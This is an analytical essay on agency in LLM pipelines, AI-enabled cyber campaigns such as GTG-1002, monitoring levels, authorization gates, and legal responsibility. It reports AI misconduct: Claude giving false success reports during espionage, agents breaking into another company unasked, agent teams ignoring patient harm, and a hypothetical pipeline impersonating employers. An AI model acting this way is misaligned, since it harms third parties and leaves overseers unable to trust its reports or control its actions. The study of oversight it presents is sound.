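| Five dimensions (Dung) | Not an agent | Low on most | Higher on most, intentionality unclear |
| Role play (Shanahan) | Plays a letter writer | Plays someone choosing how to get replies | Plays the same part with more freedom |

In the fixed version, the wording is an exception because the model writes it, using what it learned in training. If models have beliefs and desires, these might help cause its choice of words. But the script controls when to send, wait and stop, and it has no beliefs about those steps.

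The fixed version doesn't meet Butlin's condition, even if the supplier trained the model on long tasks. The model never receives a result, so it can't write one message for the sake of what it could do next. In the menu version, a reminder can change the record that the model reads later, so the model's training could affect whether this version meets the condition.

The menu version has functional agency because the model changed its choices when the bookshops closed, as long as mail could still go out. The menu limits this agency because it has no option for asking web form users to email a copy.

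On Dung's dimensions, the menu and open versions differ most in planning, because the open version can test a wording on part of the list and save the rest for later. The open version is also somewhat more autonomous, since it relies less on the builder's choice of steps. Their efficacy is similar because both can send mail without approval, although the open version can affect more things. Neither version has shown that it can reflect on its reasons and reject them.

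### Verdicts on GTG-1002 and exploit_agent

Between approvals, the GTG-1002 pipeline was probably a functional agent with narrow goals, such as getting into a particular network. According to Anthropic, Claude chose technical steps based on earlier results for hours at a time. The pipeline's efficacy was high during those hours and much lower when it needed approval. It had no norms of its own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its existence depended on what it stole.

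Claude's false reports weaken the case that the pipeline is an agent. A pipeline that records a useless password as a working one has an inaccurate model of how its actions affect outcomes, and it may adapt to successes that never happened. These errors reduce its functional agency but don't eliminate it, since people also act on mistaken beliefs and are still agents.

Several missing facts could change the verdict. The requests and replies would show whether Claude adjusted its methods after a failure or worked through a list. The instructions to each instance would show what it could have intended, which matters for Davidson's account. Checking Butlin's condition would require details of Claude's training.

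The published facts don't settle whether exploit_agent is an agent. Google believes that no person took part in the intrusion, which is evidence that exploit_agent operated independently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists independent operation and goal persistence as separate dimensions of agency, and a backup script can have the first without the second. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, describes attackers using multi-agent systems to speed up their intrusions, but a fixed script can also be fast.

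If exploit_agent's models could only fill in a set sequence, the system was close to the fixed version. If a failed attempt affected which listed step came next, it was more like the menu version. If the models could abandon the sequence and look for another way to reach the end, it resembled the open version. Investigators also need to know who chose the French websites and whether anyone gave instructions during the run.

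Victims' logs may help answer the question. Otto reports that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave noisy traces. If later attempts changed in ways that fitted the earlier failures, that would be some evidence of adaptation. Identical repeats would be evidence against it, at least for that part of the attack.

### When the three tests disagree

The tests of behaviour, prediction and inner states can give different results for the same pipeline. A script with a separate rule for every obstacle may pass the disturbance test without any internal state that represents its goal. Conversely, in the fixed version, a probe might find the goal of getting replies in the model that writes the messages, even though the pipeline ignores every result.

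A majority vote among the tests would discard useful information. If a script persists but contains no representation of the goal, an investigator should try a disturbance that the builder could not have foreseen. If the model represents the goal but the pipeline doesn't adjust, the orchestration logic is probably the limit, and a small change to the code might remove it. If the prediction score is high but the system doesn't persist, the log may have covered too few conditions.

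The investigator should therefore report the profile of results, name the account of agency behind any verdict, and avoid a single yes or no. For the menu version, the entry could read:

After most people switched to a web form, the pipeline recovered 12 of 54 lost replies. It changed its choices when its offer became worthless, but hardly changed them when no mail could be sent. Nobody examined the model's activations. The pipeline has functional agency within its four options, but it is not an agent by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues because it has no norms of its own.

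It is best to choose an account of agency that suits the question before running the tests. Otherwise, someone can see the results and then pick functional agency to make a pipeline sound alarming, or an account that almost no machine satisfies to make it sound harmless.

### Whether the difference is only verbal

This may be only a disagreement about the word "agent". In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as goal-directedness for their purposes. Floridi and Sanders instead require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that they leave out goal-directedness. A pipeline that pursues a goal is therefore an agent under the first definition, but under the second a pipeline could be an agent without pursuing any goal.

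A common way to test such an objection is to ban the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. Suppose Miehling and Barandiaran discussed the open version without the word "agent". They could agree that the pipeline changes its messages when the old ones fail, that the operator chose its goal, and that it would keep running without any replies. They would have little left to argue about, so the objection is largely right about their disagreement over this pipeline.

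It is wrong about some of the disagreements in the table. Whether a model has beliefs and desires is a question about the model, so we can't answer it by changing the definition of "agent". The same is true of whether a model would still be persistent if its role changed.

Many practical questions depend only on whether a system adapts. A defender who blocks a pipeline's usual route needs to know whether it will find another, and an operator needs to know whether a script will need rewriting when conditions change. In a 2026 analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic found that MITRE's catalogue had no identifiers for some behaviours that distinguished the highest-risk attackers, such as changing course in real time. A defender can record a change of course without deciding whether the system that made it was an agent.

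Other questions can't be answered just by knowing whether a system adapts. The open version, for example, could keep collecting replies for a report that nobody needs. To predict whether a system would abandon an end on its own, an investigator has to ask whether it has autonomy in ends.

Self-preservation needs careful interpretation because a pipeline might try to stay running just to keep getting replies, and functional agency would be enough for that. Only a system with its own norms would have a stake in continuing to exist for its own sake. This difference could matter in deciding whether a system has interests that people should respect, and Dung suggests that his dimensions may help clarify how agency bears on moral status.

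Questions of responsibility involve further senses of "agency". According to Tollon, Johnson and Noorman distinguish autonomy in the engineering sense, acting without substantial human control, from the moral autonomy that many ideas of responsibility rely on. Fourie describes legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties through their actions, so a company can have it while a far more adaptable pipeline does not.

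## Estimating the risk and placing oversight

To limit the harm a pipeline can do, an overseer needs to know how many people it can reach, whether it will find another way when blocked, and whether it can choose methods nobody had considered. Each produces a different risk, and none depends on whether the pipeline has beliefs or norms of its own.

### Reach, persistence and choice of means

Suppose the mailing pipeline is running a fraud, so every reply comes from a victim. In the fixed version, the harm grows with the number of addresses. If 1,000 addresses produce 60 victims, 10,000 similar addresses will produce about 600. The harm mostly stops when the script's assumptions fail. For example, when most people moved to a web form, the script recorded only 6 replies.

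Suppose a defender blocks the usual route after the first 200 addresses, and the block hurts each version as much as the web form did. Each version already has 12 victims and would have found another 48 without the block.

| Victims | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After the block | 5 | 14 | 38 |
| Prevented by the block | 43 | 34 | 10 |

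The same block protects more than four times as many people from the fixed version as from the open version, so a defender who blocks an adaptive pipeline should expect another attempt by a different route.

A less adaptive pipeline can still do more harm if it reaches more people. With the same block, the fixed version would have about 71 victims from 10,000 addresses, while the open version would have 50 from 1,000. A risk estimate needs to include reach, persistence and ability. Ability matters because an attacker can persist without succeeding, as the model did in Unit 42's recovered session, where it kept trying but never broke in.

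A system that chooses its own means can also harm people its operator never targeted. If few people on the list answer, the open version might write to their colleagues or pose as their employer. The fixed version can also reach a stranger, for example when an old address has a new owner, but someone can check its list beforehand. They can't check in advance whom else the open version might involve, because the model has not chosen them yet. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had asked them to.

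Reach requires only a long list. The other two risks require a system that chooses what to do based on results and has tools that give it more than one option. Functional agency is enough for both, so saying that a system "isn't really an agent" in a stricter sense offers little reassurance.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all the banned accounts, let alone all attackers. They summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

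Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these factors rather than multiplying them, as risk formulas often do, because multiplying makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero. They wanted to notice cases such as a beginner who accidentally builds a working attack tool without harmful intent. A high score therefore means that a case is worrying, but it does not predict that an attack will succeed.

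The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A change in which accounts left enough detail to classify could also have contributed. The figures show that the accounts in Anthropic's sample became riskier, but they don't establish that attackers in general did.

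About 69 percent of the attackers used Claude to prepare by developing tools and other capabilities, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between computers inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The timing matters for persistence because a model can respond to what happens when a program runs only if someone is using the model during the intrusion. In the second half of the year, the study recorded more use of Claude for work inside networks and less for developing tools.

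The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The median account used 16, and the number used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, which means it accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Technical skill was little better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Whether people used Claude through a chat window, a programming interface or a coding tool also made no significant difference.

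GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it had built orchestration that let Claude link many stages of an attack and act on the results. They expect orchestration to become the main difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers as work inside networks becomes common.

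This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one case. Guru and colleagues did not measure orchestration across all 832 accounts, so there is no correlation to compare with the 0.27. Their score also includes the model's contribution, which will usually be larger when a model does most of the work. GTG-1002's high score may therefore partly reflect how they designed the scale.

Other companies have since reported attacks that fit the conclusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on very fast intrusions by attackers who use agentic frameworks designed for security testing. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe campaigns in which AI agents used standard tools. The campaigns would have looked ordinary from a list of those tools, but the agents left distinct traces of how they operated.

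### Why a catalogue of techniques has no entry for orchestration

ATT&CK sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, and by technique, a way of achieving it. For example, collecting data is a tactic, and copying files from a computer is a technique. Because each technique is one kind of act, defenders can look for the traces it usually leaves. Orchestration is a relation between acts that determines which act comes next and what that choice depends on.

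A similar catalogue for mailing pipelines might have entries for writing a message, sending a reminder, changing the wording and closing an address. The menu and open versions could each do all four in a run, so their entries would be identical, even though only the open version could test two wordings on part of the mailing list and save the rest of the list for later.

Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK. They propose categories that would cut across the techniques and cover behaviour such as choosing targets without human direction. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 with new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention a category for orchestration.

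Such a category would be hard to apply, because defenders who see only their own network can't tell from speed alone whether a model or a fixed script is running an attack. The entry would have to require evidence of adjustment, such as a change of method that addresses why the previous attempt failed.

### Where to watch

People can look for signs of a harmful campaign at five levels, and each level shows them something different.

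| Level | What is visible | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | One request and its reply | The company running the model |
| Session | A series of linked requests and replies | The company running the model |
| Account | Everything one customer asks the model to do | The company running the model |
| Pipeline | Code, stored instructions, tool results and calls to every model | The operator, or an investigator who obtains the records |
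| Operator | The purpose of the work and what happens to the results | The operator's colleagues, and sometimes the police |

A major advantage of checking single calls is that the company can refuse a request before the pipeline receives anything useful. This approach suits requests that are harmful whatever their purpose. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models have checks of this kind, which block activities such as developing ransomware.

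A campaign's purpose may not appear in any single call. A request for a polite reminder can be the same whether the answers go to a survey company or to a fraudster, and the model may never receive information about what the pipeline does with them. Similarly, in GTG-1002, a single instance of Claude could be handling what looked like a routine technical task.

A single call may contain some evidence, but too little to act on. Suppose one account in 100,000 is running a fraud, and the content of each call is 1.01 times as probable in a fraud as in honest work. After one call, the odds of fraud are still only about 1 to 99,000. After 1,000 calls that each give independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and are roughly 1 to 5. Those odds would justify asking a person to look at the account, but not banning the customer. Calls from the same campaign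 are rarely independent, so real evidence builds up more slowly, and only if the system combines it across calls.

Watching accounts also has limits. Because exploit_agent was connected to several language models, a company supplying one of them might have seen only part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which people combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone. If an operator downloads a model and runs it on their own computers, no supplier sees any calls.

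Monitoring at the highest possible level means reading everything a customer does, which intrudes on the privacy of many honest people. It can also lead to false accusations, because a security specialist testing an employer's network may make much the same requests as an attacker. Anthropic handles some of these cases through a programme that verifies defenders and lets them continue their work.

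It is sensible to check single calls for requests that are dangerous in themselves, and sessions and accounts for patterns that develop over time. Anthropic is developing signals to detect long sequences of autonomous steps and changes of course that the model chooses. The operator of a lawful pipeline can monitor it more closely than any supplier can, because they have the code and know what the work is for.

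### Oversight for each version of the mailing pipeline

For an operator with an honest purpose, the right place for an authorization gate depends on when the important choices become known.

| Version | Main risk | Where to watch | Authorization gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same mistake reaches everyone on the list | The script, the list and a sample of messages | Before the first message, and again if the list grows |
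| Menu | Harmless steps add up to something harmful | The sequence of steps for each address | Before an unusual sequence continues |
| Open | The model uses a method or involves people that nobody considered | The whole pipeline, including notes and tool calls | Before a new kind of action, or contact with anyone not on the list |

In the fixed version, a person can read the script and know every step in advance, so approving each step during the run would add nothing. Only the wording of the messages is unknown, because the model writes it. The operator could generate the messages first, read a random sample, and approve the run only if the sample is acceptable. If 2 percent of the messages contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them.

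The menu version needs a different check because the builder can examine the four options in a few minutes, but not every sequence of them. Three of the options keep an address open, so ten rounds allow 3^10, or 59,049, sequences. Ten reminders in a row might amount to harassment, even though one is harmless. The orchestration logic could stop after two reminders and wait for a person to approve a third.

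In the open version, asking for approval of every action would be slow and probably ineffective. If an operator spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 messages, the approvals would take more than eight hours, and the operator would be unlikely to read the last hundred with much care. It is better to let the model carry out familiar actions and have the operator review only new ones. If a run produced 20 new actions, the operator could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

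The gate should be in the code that runs the tools. An instruction in the prompt to ask before contacting strangers works only if the model understands and follows it, whereas a mail program can hold every message to an address that isn't on the list, whatever the model decides. The person should also see the actual message and recipient, since a summary written by the model may leave out an important detail.

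A gate also has to come before the harm, but the last approval in GTG-1002 apparently came after the theft. A gate helps whoever controls it, and in this campaign the attackers used theirs to check Claude's work, which did nothing to protect the victims. Defenders can't install a gate in an attacker's pipeline, so they have to rely on checks by the model's supplier and on blocks in their own networks.

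### When every agent leaves safety to another

Oversight becomes harder when a pipeline divides its work among several agents, because each may do its own part well while nobody checks the whole result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can also happen in an emergency when each bystander leaves it to somebody else to help.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in teams of language-model agents. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. In the software tasks, the team's project manager divided the work and gave one part to each of eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another.

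In the first task, the agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the instructions stated that a missed case was fatal.

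The teams missed more sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

But a more capable model did not always have a larger gap. In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and attracting more views meant recommending more misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

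To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

Across the five models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points. They conclude that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap in this task.

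The size of that effect is uncertain. Adjusting for testing and noticing alone reduced the gap from 24 points to 17, so most of the reduction came from attempts to fix the program, which are closely connected with the final result. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

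The researchers then tried several remedies. A group chat helped only in some cases. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The gap also remained when they told every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or told them all to report concerns to the manager.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the teams back to the level of the single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought teams of every model to within a few points of that level, except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The document or the safety lead alone worked less consistently.

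Appointing a lead made the agents more likely to test the program and fix what they found. The document had little effect on how often they tested the program or noticed harm, but it apparently made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

Results for Opus 4.1 were similar on a separate set of ten consulting tasks, some ethically dubious. An independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. The gaps were smaller for most other models.

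All the models in the study were versions of Claude, and their goals were designed to conflict, so the figures may not apply to other teams. The remedy also assumes that a single agent would have behaved acceptably. A safety lead running on the same model would have the same faults, and an attacker who intends the harm has no reason to appoint a safety lead.

In a mailing pipeline, one model might write the messages, another choose the recipients and a third count the replies. If none of them is assigned to check whether people have asked not to be contacted, the operator could give that check to a fourth model that can stop any message and refers doubtful cases to a person.

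### What the EU's definition turns on

The legal rules use different distinctions from those that determine risk. The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that meet its definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. A system must run on machines, operate with some independence from people, and have explicit or implicit objectives. It must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A system can meet the definition whether or not it continues to learn while in use.

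Inference is the condition that separates AI systems from ordinary software. The definition excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", such as the midnight backup script. It includes language models because they learned from data how to produce text. All three versions of the mailing pipeline call a language model, so all three probably contain an AI system, even though the script controls every step in the fixed version.

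The definition thus separates the backup script from the fixed version, whereas persistence rises most between the menu version and the open version. A script with a separate rule for every obstacle might keep running despite many kinds of interference and still fall outside the definition, because people wrote all its rules.

The Commission's definition also excludes some systems that seem to pursue goals, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by rules people wrote. Dennett would predict such a program's moves by assuming that it wants to win. The definition might include a table of answers copied from the menu version's model, even though the table only looks up each step. The Commission considers how people built a system as well as how it runs, and the model made the inferences while the builder was creating the table.

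In its guidelines, the Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. This distinction is closely related to the question of where a goal is located. For example, a company's assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its purpose is to help a particular department. Implicit objectives may be deduced from a system's behaviour, so the results of a disturbance test could be evidence of them.

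The Commission expects that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition of an AI system will face no requirements under the Act, because most duties depend on how people use a system. The guidelines, dated 29 July 2025, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update them as new cases arise.

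### What American reporting duties turn on

California and New York have laws that require the developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

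- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

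A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", committing certain serious crimes without such oversight, giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

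Reach therefore matters a great deal under this law, and persistence matters only indirectly. An adaptive pipeline that stole from a few hundred people would be far below the threshold for damage. The law also excludes harm done by a model together with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A developer might therefore not have to report a large fraud in which a fixed script used the model only to polish some sentences.

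The condition about human oversight is harder to apply because the law's definitions don't explain how much review would make oversight "meaningful". In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved the main escalations after a few minutes of review, but Claude worked alone for hours between those approvals. A record of who decided what, and what they saw before deciding, would be much better evidence of oversight than a statement that a person was "in the loop".

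New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amendments, sets a much shorter deadline.

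| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
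| First annual summary of incidents | Due on 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a separate New York standard is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a national one.

The original New York act used a different test, which the amendments removed. In an earlier text from the New York State Senate, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" counted as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test was closer to the distinction between the ends people set and the means a model chooses. It could have covered a model that broke into an outside company's systems to finish an ordinary task, even if nobody was hurt. But it would have been hard to apply, because a user who requests a result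 has, in a sense, also requested the steps needed to get it.

Both states require little detail. Their reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The forms need not cover who chose the target, which steps the model chose, or whether it tried another route after a failure. A developer could add this information to the description. Regulators would need it to distinguish a script with a long list from a pipeline that will look for a way around the next block.

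## Assigning responsibility to operators, builders and model providers

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The Morris worm followed the instructions he had written, and nobody took it for an agent. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. According to the federal appeal court's opinion in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris wanted to show how poor network security was, using a program that would spread widely without anyone noticing.

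Morris's plan failed because he underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer, and so set its copying rate too high. If the worm found a copy of itself already on a computer, it still copied itself one time in seven, so a computer it reached 70 more times would gather about ten extra copies. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

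### Why the unplanned damage did not excuse Morris

The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" also applied to the loss, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause it. The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version required knowledge for both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" only before the access.

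A House committee had described the new crime as "malicious damage", which gave Morris's case some support. The judges gave more weight to the law's wording and the history of that wording, and they upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

The court treated the worm's access to other computers as Morris's own because he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account, even though he didn't choose them one by one. By the same reasoning, the hacker in Unit 42's case would be responsible for a break-in at an address that DeepSeek had picked.

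The ruling is less useful when nobody wanted a break-in. Congress chose "intentionally" partly to spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". Suppose an operator asks the open version of the mailing pipeline for survey replies, and the model breaks into a mail server to get them. The operator has not intentionally accessed the server. Congress has since split the crime into three forms, with heavier penalties for people who cause damage intentionally or recklessly, but each form still requires that a person did something knowingly or intentionally.

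### Four questions about the mailing pipeline

An investigator can assign responsibility for a campaign by asking who intended its goal, who foresaw the means or should have, who could have stopped it, and who profited. Intention comes first because whoever intended the harm usually bears most of the blame. The other questions matter more when nobody intended the harm, or when the person who did had help.

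If the mailing pipeline is a fraud, its operator intended the fraud in all three versions and is equally guilty whether a script or a model chose each reminder. The guilt of the builder who wrote the orchestration logic depends largely on what the builder knew. A builder who wrote it for the fraud shares the guilt, while one who sold a general mailing program to a stranger usually doesn't.

Much the same is true of the company that provides the model. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by offering the attackers' group the same service as everyone else and failing to remove the group. A model provider that detected the fraud and kept serving the account would have a much weaker defense.

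The operators in GTG-1002 intended the espionage. If Anthropic is right to link them to the Chinese state, they are unlikely to appear in court, but that failure of enforcement doesn't make anyone else more to blame. Whether Anthropic shares any responsibility depends on what it should have foreseen and how soon it could have stopped the campaign.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator is honest. For example, an operator might only want answers to a survey, but each version of the pipeline causes a different harm that nobody asked for.

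| | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | 20 of 1,000 messages falsely state that the law requires an answer | Some people get ten reminders | The model writes to people in their employers' names |
| Which person intended it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who should have foreseen it | The operator | The builder | The builder and the provider, at least in general terms |
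| Who could have stopped it | The operator, before the first message | The builder, with a limit; the operator, during the run | The builder, with an authorization gate; the provider, if its checks could recognize it |
| Who profited | The operator from the replies, the others from fees | The same | The same |

In the fixed version, the operator could have read a sample of the messages before sending any. If the builder gave the operator no way to do so, the builder shares the blame. The provider is further from the harm, although it should warn customers if it knows that its model often invents legal duties.

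In the menu version, the model chose the reminders one at a time, and no one planned to send ten. But the builder wrote a menu with no limit on reminders, and didn't need to know anything about language models to see that the model could choose "send a reminder" repeatedly. The operator could also have checked the log after the third or fourth reminder.

In the open version, nobody listed impersonation as an option. The builder gave the model a mail tool that accepted any sender's name, and could have limited it to one. The provider trained the model, so it is in the best position to know how often the model deceives people to finish a task. However, the provider may see only a request for a polite message from an employer, which looks like a routine request from a personnel department.

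Profit is a poor reason to blame someone, since a shareholder can profit from a fraud without knowing about it, though it is a better reason to make someone pay. Here, the operator benefits from each extra reply, while the builder and provider earn the same fees whether or not the messages are honest. If the builder were paid for each reply, it would have less reason to limit the reminders, and a court might reasonably expect more care from it.

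### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict everything those machines will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for all of it. Our traditional ideas of responsibility give us no one else to blame. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

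Taken strictly, his argument applies to all three versions of the pipeline, because nobody can predict the exact words a language model will write. But people can control something they can't predict if they can check it or limit it in advance, as they can in the fixed and menu versions.

The open version could create a responsibility gap, because the model may produce a method that nobody considered and use it before anyone checks it. Nobody would be to blame only if nobody intended the harm, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, everyone took proper care, and nobody had a real chance to stop it.

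The second condition is the hardest to meet. A builder needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, just as a person who lets a dangerous dog run loose can be at fault for a bite without knowing whom it would bite. Before July 2026, a company might have argued that it couldn't have expected agents to break into another firm to do well on a test. Any company that now gives a capable model a hard task and powerful tools has had a well-publicized warning. There may therefore be a responsibility gap the first time a kind of incident happens, but it may be much harder to claim one after that.

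Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reply that Matthias discussed only part of the problem. They separate four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their part in what happened to those it affected.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain to citizens a decision that relied on the system.
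- **Active responsibility:** people don't know, or don't feel, that they have a duty to prevent harm.

A pipeline can have some of these gaps and not others. If a tax office used the menu version to chase late payers, the head of the office might clearly be to blame for harassment but still be unable to tell a citizen why she got ten letters and her neighbour got two. The teams of agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had something like the fourth gap, since each coder left safety to another, and people who build a pipeline together can do the same.

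Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves, and at least one person involved must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. The open version that poses as employers fails the first condition because it responded to the operator's wish for replies but not to their equally real wish not to deceive anyone. The proposal is useful for planning a campaign, but investigators can't use it to decide whom to blame after a campaign in which nobody followed it.

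Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding changes, and that at least some of them remain available when a machine causes harm. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that harm caused by these machines leaves no gap in responsibility. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, as with much storm damage, and if someone didn't, that person is indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is that people build machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable.

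Hindriks and Veluwenkamp seem right about blame in the mailing example. If the builder, the operator and the provider all took proper care and the open version still found a new way to deceive people, looking for a culprit would be a mistake. But the people it deceived would still have suffered a loss. Somebody would have to decide who bears that loss, and the system, unlike a storm, has an owner who earns money from it.

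### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. In American defamation law, for example, a politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI systems don't have intentions as people do. If the law still required intent, a company could escape liability by giving a job to a program instead of an employee.

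Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or make someone pay regardless of how careful they were. The law already uses such standards in many places, and it sometimes treats people as intending the foreseeable results of what they do. The people and companies that design, supply and use the program would have the legal duties, and the program itself wouldn't pay anything. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with a machine shouldn't reduce the care anyone owes.

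One well-known objective standard is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

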